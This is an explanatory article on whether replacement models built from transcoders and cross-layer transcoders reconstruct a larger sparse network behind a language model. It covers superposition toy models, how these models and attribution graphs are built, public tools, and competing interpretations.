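# Replacement Models as Attempts to Build the Larger Sparse Network Behind a Language Model

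## The hypothesis of a larger sparse network and what it predicts

A replacement model is a copy of a language model with some of its layers swapped for much wider ones. Nearly all the units in the wide layers are inactive at any moment, and each unit should ideally stand for a single recognizable thing. People build replacement models mainly to trace how a language model arrives at an answer, but the models also bear on a hypothesis about neural networks in general. In 2022 a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an ordinary neural network behaves like a noisy, compressed version of a much larger network in which few units are active at once and each stands for one thing. If the hypothesis is right, a good replacement model is a rough reconstruction of that larger sparse network. Otherwise there is no such network to reconstruct, though a replacement model may still be a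 useful approximation of the language model.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term as a central part of its account of transformers.

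A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can gain information about the noun "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately through a row of neurons and adds the result back to the stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the toy networks described below, that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

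Interpreting a network would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons in vision networks do, responding to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Directions in a model's vector space often match single concepts better than neurons do. In the best-known example, researchers took a model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman", and got a result close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The usual working assumption is therefore that a feature is a direction, and that its strength is how far the current vector extends along that direction.

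A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Most features are also sparse, meaning they are absent most of the time. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music.

### The claim and its two parts

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) puts these facts together. A network can use almost-perpendicular directions to hold more features than it has dimensions or neurons, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are rare, since they are seldom active together. The paper goes further and conjectures that the networks people train in practice are "noisily simulating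 larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have a neuron for every feature and no interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses the proportions as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the hypothesis depend on a guess about what larger networks would do.

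The conjecture has two parts. The first is that one vector can store many features in a way that lets them be recovered. The second is that the network can carry out the larger network's operations while those features still overlap. Evidence for storage is not necessarily evidence for computation, and a network that only stored the features would not be simulating the larger network.

The limits on storing features also differ from the limits on computing with them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit. The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But if a network of that width and fixed depth has to be able to compute any selection from a certain family of pairwise ANDs (is feature A present together with feature B?), it can compute only on the order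 of m²/log m of them. This bound applies to whole families of tasks, and a particular function may need fewer neurons. Even so, the larger network could store far more features than it can compute with.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a simple case of storage, five features share a plane. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the current vector with that feature's arrow.

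When only feature 1 is on, it reads 1, as it should. The other four should read zero, but its two neighbors read cos 72°, about 0.31, and the two on the far side read cos 144°, about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also removes the positive ones, but it lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. Lengthening the arrows to about 1.2 and changing the bias to about −0.45 brings feature 1 back to 1 and keeps the rest at zero.

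Things get worse when two features are active together.

| Active features | Raw readings of features 1 to 5 | After a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

Neighboring features strengthen each other's signals when both are active. Features 1 and 3 instead cancel each other out, and feature 2 appears to be active when it isn't. Whether a network can function despite such errors depends on how often they occur. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and two or more on only about 2%.

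Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon arrangement by training a small network on synthetic inputs. Each input x was a list of five feature values, and the researchers varied how often those values were zero. The network compressed x into two dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the arrow that represents one feature. Training penalized errors more heavily on some features, which made them more important. When all five features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their arrows forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the inputs.

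The ReLU matters because the loss from a single active feature i includes a term ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² for every other feature j, and that term is zero whenever the overlap is negative or small enough for the bias to cancel. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, with two features pointing in opposite directions in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout explains nearly all of the variance in each, while the best linear readout explains only half, however rare they are. A simple linear probe can therefore miss half the variance of a feature that is present and recoverable.

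### Computing with overlapping features

To study computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The network had 40 neurons for 100 features. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per feature and would have needed 200. When inputs were frequently active, each neuron served one feature. As inputs became sparser, more neurons served several features, until all of them did, and the network still approximated the function. In one case the researchers traced, a neuron carried two features at unequal strengths, so the first interfered heavily with the second but was barely affected by it. Another neuron lowered the second feature's output whenever it would have been falsely positive, and the final ReLU set the resulting negative value to zero.

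Absolute value takes only one input, but a simulated network should also be able to combine features. The Universal-AND problem tests this. Given many yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on at once, one layer of neurons must make the AND of every pair readable. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this problem with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron.

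In the simple solution that emerged, each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: those with the positive weight on both inputs (A), on the first only (B1), on the second only (B2), and on neither (C). If each letter stands for its group's average activation, then with a bias of 0.05, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) equals 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces this noise.

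Earlier theoretical constructions used sparse wiring, with each neuron connected to a small share of the inputs. Newgas's circuit is dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. Training did not give each pair of inputs its own neuron, even when there were enough neurons to do so. Newgas suggests this is because a dense circuit averages out more noise when few inputs are on, and because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favors spreading the computation across many neurons. The inputs were not themselves in superposition, so the toy model shows neurons shared among many operations but leaves out the extra difficulty of overlapping inputs.

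Newgas also raises a deflationary interpretation. With the first layer frozen at random values, a trained readout still recovers the ANDs, with a loss worse by only a constant factor. Other combinations, such as "one or the other but not both", are readable from the same neurons. A function can therefore be readable from a layer that was never trained to compute it. Counting every readable function would greatly overcount the units of the larger network, because the model never uses many of those functions.

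Training does not always find such solutions either. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Under the usual squared-error loss, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they penalized the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons per input and sharing each neuron among ten to twelve inputs. An earlier toy model of the same kind had seemed to compute in superposition, until other researchers traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the target. Language models train on neither of these losses, so we don't know which result is the better guide to them.

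### From toys to real models

In the toy models, the larger network exists by construction. The experimenters chose the features and the function, and could check what training did with them. Elhage and colleagues emphasized that sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" in their setting, and not just a convenient interpretation after the fact. But they called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of single-purpose and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other regular geometry.

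Their evidence from real models was indirect. Real networks contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which is consistent with superposition if later layers detect rarer features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, and the features don't interfere.

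*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to a realistic test. It takes a layer of 8,192 sparse neurons from a transformer trained on natural language, so nobody picked the features by hand, and trains an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The normalized squared error is only 0.078, so a dense layer can evidently approximate a sparse one eight times its width. This doesn't show whether the layers of an ordinary language model also approximate a larger sparse network, since no such network existed for them to copy.

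### Five predictions

Nobody chooses a language model's features in advance, so researchers have no known set of features to check their results against. They can instead try to build the larger network from the model and test whether it behaves as the hypothesis implies. They do this chiefly with transcoders, which are wide layers of sparse units trained to stand in for MLPs. The predictions below are inferences from the hypothesis; Elhage and colleagues did not list them.

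1. The copy should reproduce the model's behavior alone, with nothing from the original patched in to correct it. If the real model is a degraded version of the larger network, the larger network ought to predict text at least as well. It might do slightly better, because interference is a cost. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe connections that exist only because features overlap as noise that raises the loss or at best does nothing for it. Failing this test would count against the hypothesis more than passing it would count in favor, because a very wide layer can imitate a function without sharing its structure.

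2. Any shortfall should shrink as the copy gets wider, or else look like interference. A copy with too few units will miss the rarest features first, and adding units should recover them. Some error should remain even in a perfect copy, because the real MLP's output contains noise that a clean network would not reproduce. This gives the hypothesis a loophole, since its defenders could write off any leftover error as noise. The loophole closes if one checks what the leftover does. Interference should be useless or harmful to the model's predictions, so an error term that the model needs in order to predict well is missing computation.

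3. The copy should respond to perturbation as the model does. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the real network may be doing "the same thing as" the larger one, and two systems doing the same thing should change in the same way when someone suppresses or strengthens the same feature in both. This asks for much more than matching outputs on ordinary text. Agreement should not be perfect, though. Overlapping directions give the real model weak spots that a clean network would lack: in the storage toy, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Disturbances spread thinly over many features are where the two should come apart, and strong changes to a single feature are where they should agree.

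4. Independent attempts should find the same units. If the larger network is a fact about the model, building it twice from different random starting points should give roughly the same result. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in a toy with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two networks from different random seeds and compared the connections between features. The connections that the task called for were strongly positive in both networks, while the interference connections in one bore no relation to those in the other. The features there were given in advance, so the agreement was about wiring, and the note asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. Disagreement between attempts would also be harder to interpret than agreement. Good reconstruction does not by itself pin down a unique set of directions, as Shi and colleagues stress, so two attempts may differ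 because the method is loose even when there is a right answer.

5. The copy's connections should be sparse. The real model forces all communication between layers through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so features that have nothing to do with each other end up connected by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* spells out the hope: identify the accidental connections, remove them, and what remains is a sparse network of the circuits that training was pushing toward. Dense wiring in the small network is no objection. In the Universal-AND toy every neuron feeds every output, yet in the larger network that it stands in for, each AND has exactly two inputs. This is nonetheless the shakiest of the five predictions. Having few units active at once does not strictly require that each unit have few connections, and a larger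 network with clean, rarely active units and tangled wiring would satisfy much of the hypothesis while being of little use to anyone trying to read it.

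## How a replacement model is built

Testing these predictions requires a candidate for the larger sparse network. Most current candidates are cross-layer transcoders, which grew out of two simpler methods, sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders. All three have nearly the same formula, but researchers train them to output different things, and what each is trained to output determines which part of the hypothesis it can test.

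### From splitting vectors to imitating layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x from one point in a language model, converts it into a much longer list of numbers z, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + b′

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. A row of the matrix E, the feature's encoder vector, sets how strongly the feature responds to x. The corresponding column of D, its decoder vector, is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the total activation that drives most entries of z to zero. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), z is often at least 32 times as long as x.

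SAEs address only the storage half of the hypothesis. They identify the features present in a vector, but the model's own neurons still compute new features from old ones, and that computation is hard to describe feature by feature. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two features in its input. Raising p from 0 to 1 increases the neuron's output by 1 if q is 1, but has no effect if q is 0. The effect of p therefore depends on q, and an SAE feature located after the MLP usually combines the outputs of many such neurons.

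A transcoder uses the same formula with a different target. It takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its loss is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² plus the sparsity penalty. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed this idea, which others had already suggested, and trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The change of target doesn't seem to make features harder to understand. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

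What it buys is linearity. A transcoder feature reads before the MLP's nonlinear step and writes after it. Between the output of one feature and the input of a feature in a later layer there is then only the residual stream (leaving attention aside for now), and in the residual stream vectors simply add up. The contribution of an earlier feature i to the input of a later feature j is

(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

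Only the activation depends on the text, because the dot product is computed from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues used the dot product to interpret features without looking at any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, they took the dot product of its encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature represents surnames, mainly Polish ones.

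The nonlinearity remains, but it is now inside each feature, in the function that turns the feature's summed input into an activation. A transcoder could represent the neuron above as a "p and q" feature that receives p and q in fixed proportions. The larger network behind the Universal-AND toy also has this form. Transcoders are therefore much better candidates for the larger network than SAEs.

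### Letting one feature write to many layers

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) imitate each MLP separately, which tends to produce chains of near-duplicate features. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, and each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Information written early therefore fades unless later layers keep amplifying it, and a PLT needs a new feature for each round of amplification. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in a small research model, a PLT produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

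They addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the chain to features at layer 1. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but their causal structure may no longer match the model's.

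For a model with L layers, let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, and y(ℓ) the MLP's true output. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the CLT's prediction of the MLP output adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. This suits features in superposition. In the pentagon example, the bias that removed the false readings also weakened the true one. A JumpReLU with its threshold just above 0.31 would remove the same false readings and leave the true one at 1.

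Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ over layers and features of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate. The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. With c = 1, it gives 0.76, 0.995 and 1.00 when ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ is 1, 3 and 10. The total is therefore close to a count of the active features, and the penalty puts little pressure on strong features to weaken.

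Joining the decoders also lowers the penalty when features are merged. Take a feature with an activation of 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined decoder has length 2 and incurs a penalty of 0.96. Four separate features writing the same vectors would incur a total of 3.05. The penalty therefore biases CLTs toward describing a computation as one early feature with many outputs, whether or not the model works that way.

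Ameisen and colleagues aimed for activation counts in the low hundreds per token because early trials at that level gave interpretable graphs. They also chose the number of features. The sparsity of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is therefore a design choice, not a finding. A CLT can provide evidence about the larger network through how well it reproduces the original model under these constraints, and through whether its features have the properties that the hypothesis implies.

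*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by five organizations, which found that the activation functions ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK (which keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest) all worked reasonably well. On GPT-2, CLTs generally beat PLTs even with about the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The teams also tried skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. On GPT-2, these had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but mostly gave less complete graphs.

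### A two-layer example

A model with two layers, one token position and a residual stream of two numbers is enough to show the whole procedure. The example omits attention and normalization. The token's starting vector is (2, 1). The first MLP outputs (0, 2.5), which brings the stream to (2, 3.5). The second outputs (4, 1), which brings it to a final vector of (6, 4.5).

The CLT has one feature per layer:

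| | Feature A (layer 1) | Feature B (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1 |
| Decoder vector for layer 1 | (0, 1) | none |
| Decoder vector for layer 2 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

During training, both features read the original model's stream. Feature A reads (2, 1) and gets 2, which is above its threshold. It predicts a first MLP output of 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2), which misses the true output by (0, 0.5). Feature B reads (2, 3.5) and gets 3.5. The prediction for the second MLP adds the contributions of both features to get 2 × (0, 0.5) + 3.5 × (1, 0) = (3.5, 1), which misses by (0.5, 0).

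Each miss adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss, which comes to 0.5. This example sets c = 1 and λ = 0.1 in the sparsity loss. Feature A's joined decoder has length √1.25, about 1.12, so its term is tanh(2.24) = 0.98. Feature B's term is tanh(3.5), just under 1. The sparsity loss is therefore 0.20, and the total loss is 0.70. Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and thresholds to lower the total loss over billions of tokens.

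### The full and the local replacement model

Once they have a trained CLT, researchers can use it in two ways, and the difference matters for every result that follows.

In the full replacement model, the CLT's predictions replace the MLP outputs, and attention works as usual. Nothing corrects the CLT's errors, so errors in earlier layers give features in later layers inputs that did not occur in training. In the two-layer example, the first MLP's output is now (0, 2), so feature B's input is 3 instead of 3.5, and the error at the second layer grows from 0.5 to 1.

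| | Original model | Full replacement | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of first MLP | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) + error (0, 0.5) |
| Stream entering layer 2 | (2, 3.5) | (2, 3) | (2, 3.5) |
| Activation of feature B | – | 3 | 3.5 |
| Output of second MLP | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (3.5, 1) + error (0.5, 0) |
| Final vector | (6, 4.5) | (5, 4) | (6, 4.5) |

Thresholds can make the damage much worse. If feature B's threshold were 3.2, it would activate on the original stream but stay off in the full replacement model, and the final vector would be (2, 4). Real models have many more layers in which such mistakes can build up. With the best CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their small model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

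The local replacement model corrects for what the features miss on one particular prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt, record the vector that the features miss at each layer and token position, and add these vectors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws from each other position) and the normalization divisors. The result matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly for that prompt.

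That match is not evidence that the features are good, because the correction is defined as whatever must be added to the predicted output to get the MLP's actual output. Suppose training had gone badly and feature A's decoder for the first layer were (0, −1). The predicted output would be (0, −2), the correction would become (0, 4.5), and the stream entering layer 2 would still be (2, 3.5). With no features at all, the corrections would be the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect.

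Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at a chosen point and diverges from it elsewhere. If anything, this comparison overstates the local model's accuracy. A first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at the chosen point, so it correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, whereas the local model is only guaranteed to have the right value. If every feature were deleted, its MLP outputs would not change at all when the input changed. Only experiments can show whether the real local model responds correctly, which depends on how much of the computation its features have captured.

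The first prediction, that the copy should work with nothing from the original patched in, is therefore about the full replacement model. Even that model keeps the original's token vectors, attention layers and normalization. A CLT is a candidate only for the part of the larger network that does the MLPs' work.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers mostly use the local model to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at a particular next token. A graph has four types of node:

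- Token nodes stand for the starting vectors of the tokens in the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, with a separate node for each position where a feature is active.
- Error nodes stand for the corrections, one for each layer and token position.
- Output nodes stand for the logits of likely next tokens. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

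Error nodes can have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The correction is the part of the MLP's output that the features missed, so the graph does not show what produced it. If an important path leads back to an error node, it cannot be traced any further.

An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of activation in s changes the input to t. For a CLT, w adds up the effects of all the vectors that s writes from its own layer up to the layer just before t. Some of these effects travel straight along the residual stream, and that part of the weight is the same for every prompt. Others pass through attention heads to later token positions. With the attention patterns frozen, this route is linear too, but its strength depends on the prompt. The graph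 therefore shows what information moved between positions and leaves out why the model moved it.

Because every path between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Feature B in the example has three incoming edges:

- From the token: (2, 1) · (0, 1) = 1
- From feature A: 2 × [(0, 1) · (0, 1)] = 2
- From the layer 1 error node: (0, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5

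They add up to 3.5, the activation of feature B. Now suppose the logit of some output token equals the first number in the final vector, which is 6. The input token contributes 2, feature B contributes 3.5 and the layer 2 error node contributes 0.5. Feature A has no direct edge to this logit because neither of its decoder vectors changes the first number, so it affects the logit only through feature B.

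One backward pass through the model gives all the incoming edges of a node, so the compute needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features. Only around a hundred features are active at each position, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, which is far too many to read.

Pruning makes the graph manageable. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then M covers paths one step long, M² covers paths two steps long, and so on. The sum

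M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other along all paths. In the example, feature B supplies 3.5/6 of the logit's input and feature A supplies 2/3.5 of feature B's. Feature A therefore has an influence of 2/6, or about 0.33, despite having no direct edge. The two error nodes have about 0.08 each, so pruning would remove them first.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt about an invented organization, a cutoff of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. They calculate influence from absolute values, so an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that excites it.

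Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group features that play similar roles. In one graph, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The grouping is manual and partly subjective, and the published diagrams are simplified further. The diagrams are therefore several steps removed from the replacement model and are weak evidence about the larger network, even when they look sensible.

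### Size and cost

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on two models.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Total features, smallest to largest CLT | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training tokens, largest CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average active features per token, largest CLT | 88 | 235 |

In the largest CLTs, roughly one feature in 100,000 is active at a time. These networks are very sparse, though the training objective made them so. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, while the small model was built for research.

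The researchers estimated for outsiders how much computation it would take to train CLTs on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, running at half its peak speed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours.

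Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. A feature in the first layer of a 16-layer model needs 16 decoder vectors, and the number falls to one by the last layer. A full CLT for such a model has 136 blocks of decoder vectors, compared with 16 for a set of PLTs with the same number of features, and the CLT's total grows with the square of the number of layers. With 65,536 features per layer and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, the CLT has about 20 billion parameters.

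Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT of that size on Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta with about one billion parameters, so the replacement for its MLPs was many times larger than the whole model. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

Some methods reduce the resources needed. Since few features are active at once, software can skip the decoder vectors of the inactive ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, report that this makes computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, although the parameters still take up as much memory. They also start their CLTs from trained single-layer models, leaving out later features that closely match ones already chosen from earlier layers.

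The standard loss compares each layer's output with the original's, using the original's activations as input, so training never tests the full replacement model. Draye and colleagues tried to train directly for the final goal by optimizing a measure of how much of a graph's influence runs through features instead of errors, but the results were unstable and noisy.

### Public tools and dictionaries

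Anthropic has not released its own training code or the CLTs for its models, so independent work relies on open substitutes. The main tool for drawing graphs is circuit-tracer, a free library that Hanna and colleagues developed in Anthropic's fellowship program. It computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change a feature's activation and see how the output changes. By default it attributes from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. Using it with Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics card with about 15 gigabytes of memory, but people without one can generate graphs on the website Neuronpedia. The library's "ReplacementModel" object bundles the original model with its transcoders and is not a full replacement model in the sense used here.

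Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, analyzes transcoders but doesn't train them. *CLT-Forge* trains CLTs, passes them to circuit-tracer for analysis, and automatically generates descriptions of their features. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains another training library, which computes activations during training instead of storing them.

The trained sets of features, or dictionaries, come from several groups. The *circuit-tracer* package page lists most of those below. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied the Gemma 3 dictionaries, released on December 19, 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds the set for Llama 3.1 8B, and its authors have also released their own TopK transcoders.

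| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders (nominal size) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 426K and 2.5M features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 524K features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | none listed |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | yes | 256K and 512K features |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | yes | none listed |

The library gained support for TopK transcoders in spring 2026. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) also announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include sparse features for attention, from the OpenMOSS team.

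Public CLTs thus exist mainly for models of one or two billion parameters or fewer, with GPT-OSS 20B the exception. Outside researchers testing larger models have to rely mostly on PLTs, which lack the cross-layer connections. The Gemma 3 release is useful for testing the hypothesis because it includes repeat runs from different random seeds for some settings, including CLTs. Researchers can use these to check whether independent runs find the same features, without doing the training themselves.

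## Four views of what a replacement model shows

Researchers disagree about what a replacement model represents. Some think it approximates a larger sparse network that underlies the language model. Others treat it as a stand-in that suggests hypotheses to test in the original. A third, more worrying possibility is that it gets the same results on ordinary text through a different computation. A fourth view is that much of the sparse structure was already in the language model's own neurons. Some researchers hold more than one of these views, and few defend any without qualification.

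### The network is real and the dictionaries are too small

On the reconstruction view, the larger sparse network exists and a replacement model is an incomplete copy of it. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that language models store features in superposition. If so, a method that searches for sparse directions should find meaningful ones, and SAEs later did. This is the best support for the view, and even Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who criticizes the view in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), calls this successful prediction great science.

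The view also explains why replacement models make errors. A language model can recall many facts for which nobody has found a feature. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors of their CLTs partly to dictionaries too small to cover every concept the model may represent.

But Ameisen and colleagues don't endorse the whole view. They warn that a CLT with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the model's, and that the difference would show up on unusual inputs. They also describe the field's goal as interpretable units joined by connections that are valid on every input. A finished copy of the larger network would meet that goal, but they say their own graphs fall short because each is valid only locally.

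Smith describes this view to argue against it. He separates a weak claim, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. The "strong feature hypothesis" adds that each direction has a single, understandable meaning, so a large enough catalog of features would describe the model completely. Smith accepts the weak claim but points out that finding many features does little to support the strong one, since researchers may be finding only the parts of the model that fit. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the strong version had been very influential, though rarely stated, and that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong.

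Smith argues that some knowledge is not held by any single unit. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the resulting positions were better on average. No part of the program represents this reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Smith takes the general point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that a system cannot explicitly state every rule it follows, because it would need a further rule for applying each statement, and so on without end. This is a serious objection to cataloging features with SAEs. It is weaker against replacement models, because the connections between units in the larger sparse network could hold such knowledge.

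### A source of hypotheses

In the proxy view, researchers use attribution graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods, such as experiments on the original model. This view makes no claim about a larger network. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath set it out in their part of the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model, so the three researchers expect that understanding them will take a patchwork of methods at different levels, much as biology includes both molecular biology and ecology. Attribution graphs are useful because the mechanisms are often too surprising to guess in advance.

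The strength of this approach is that the conclusion rests on the experiment and not on the replacement model. For example, "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", so "the file" can be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Hanna and Mueller used transcoder graphs for Llama 3.2 1B to find features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence. When they intervened on these features, the model continued the sentence differently. That result would stand even if there were no larger sparse network. Smith has come close to this view, and values SAEs as approximations and exploratory tools, not as a way to find the model's true variables.

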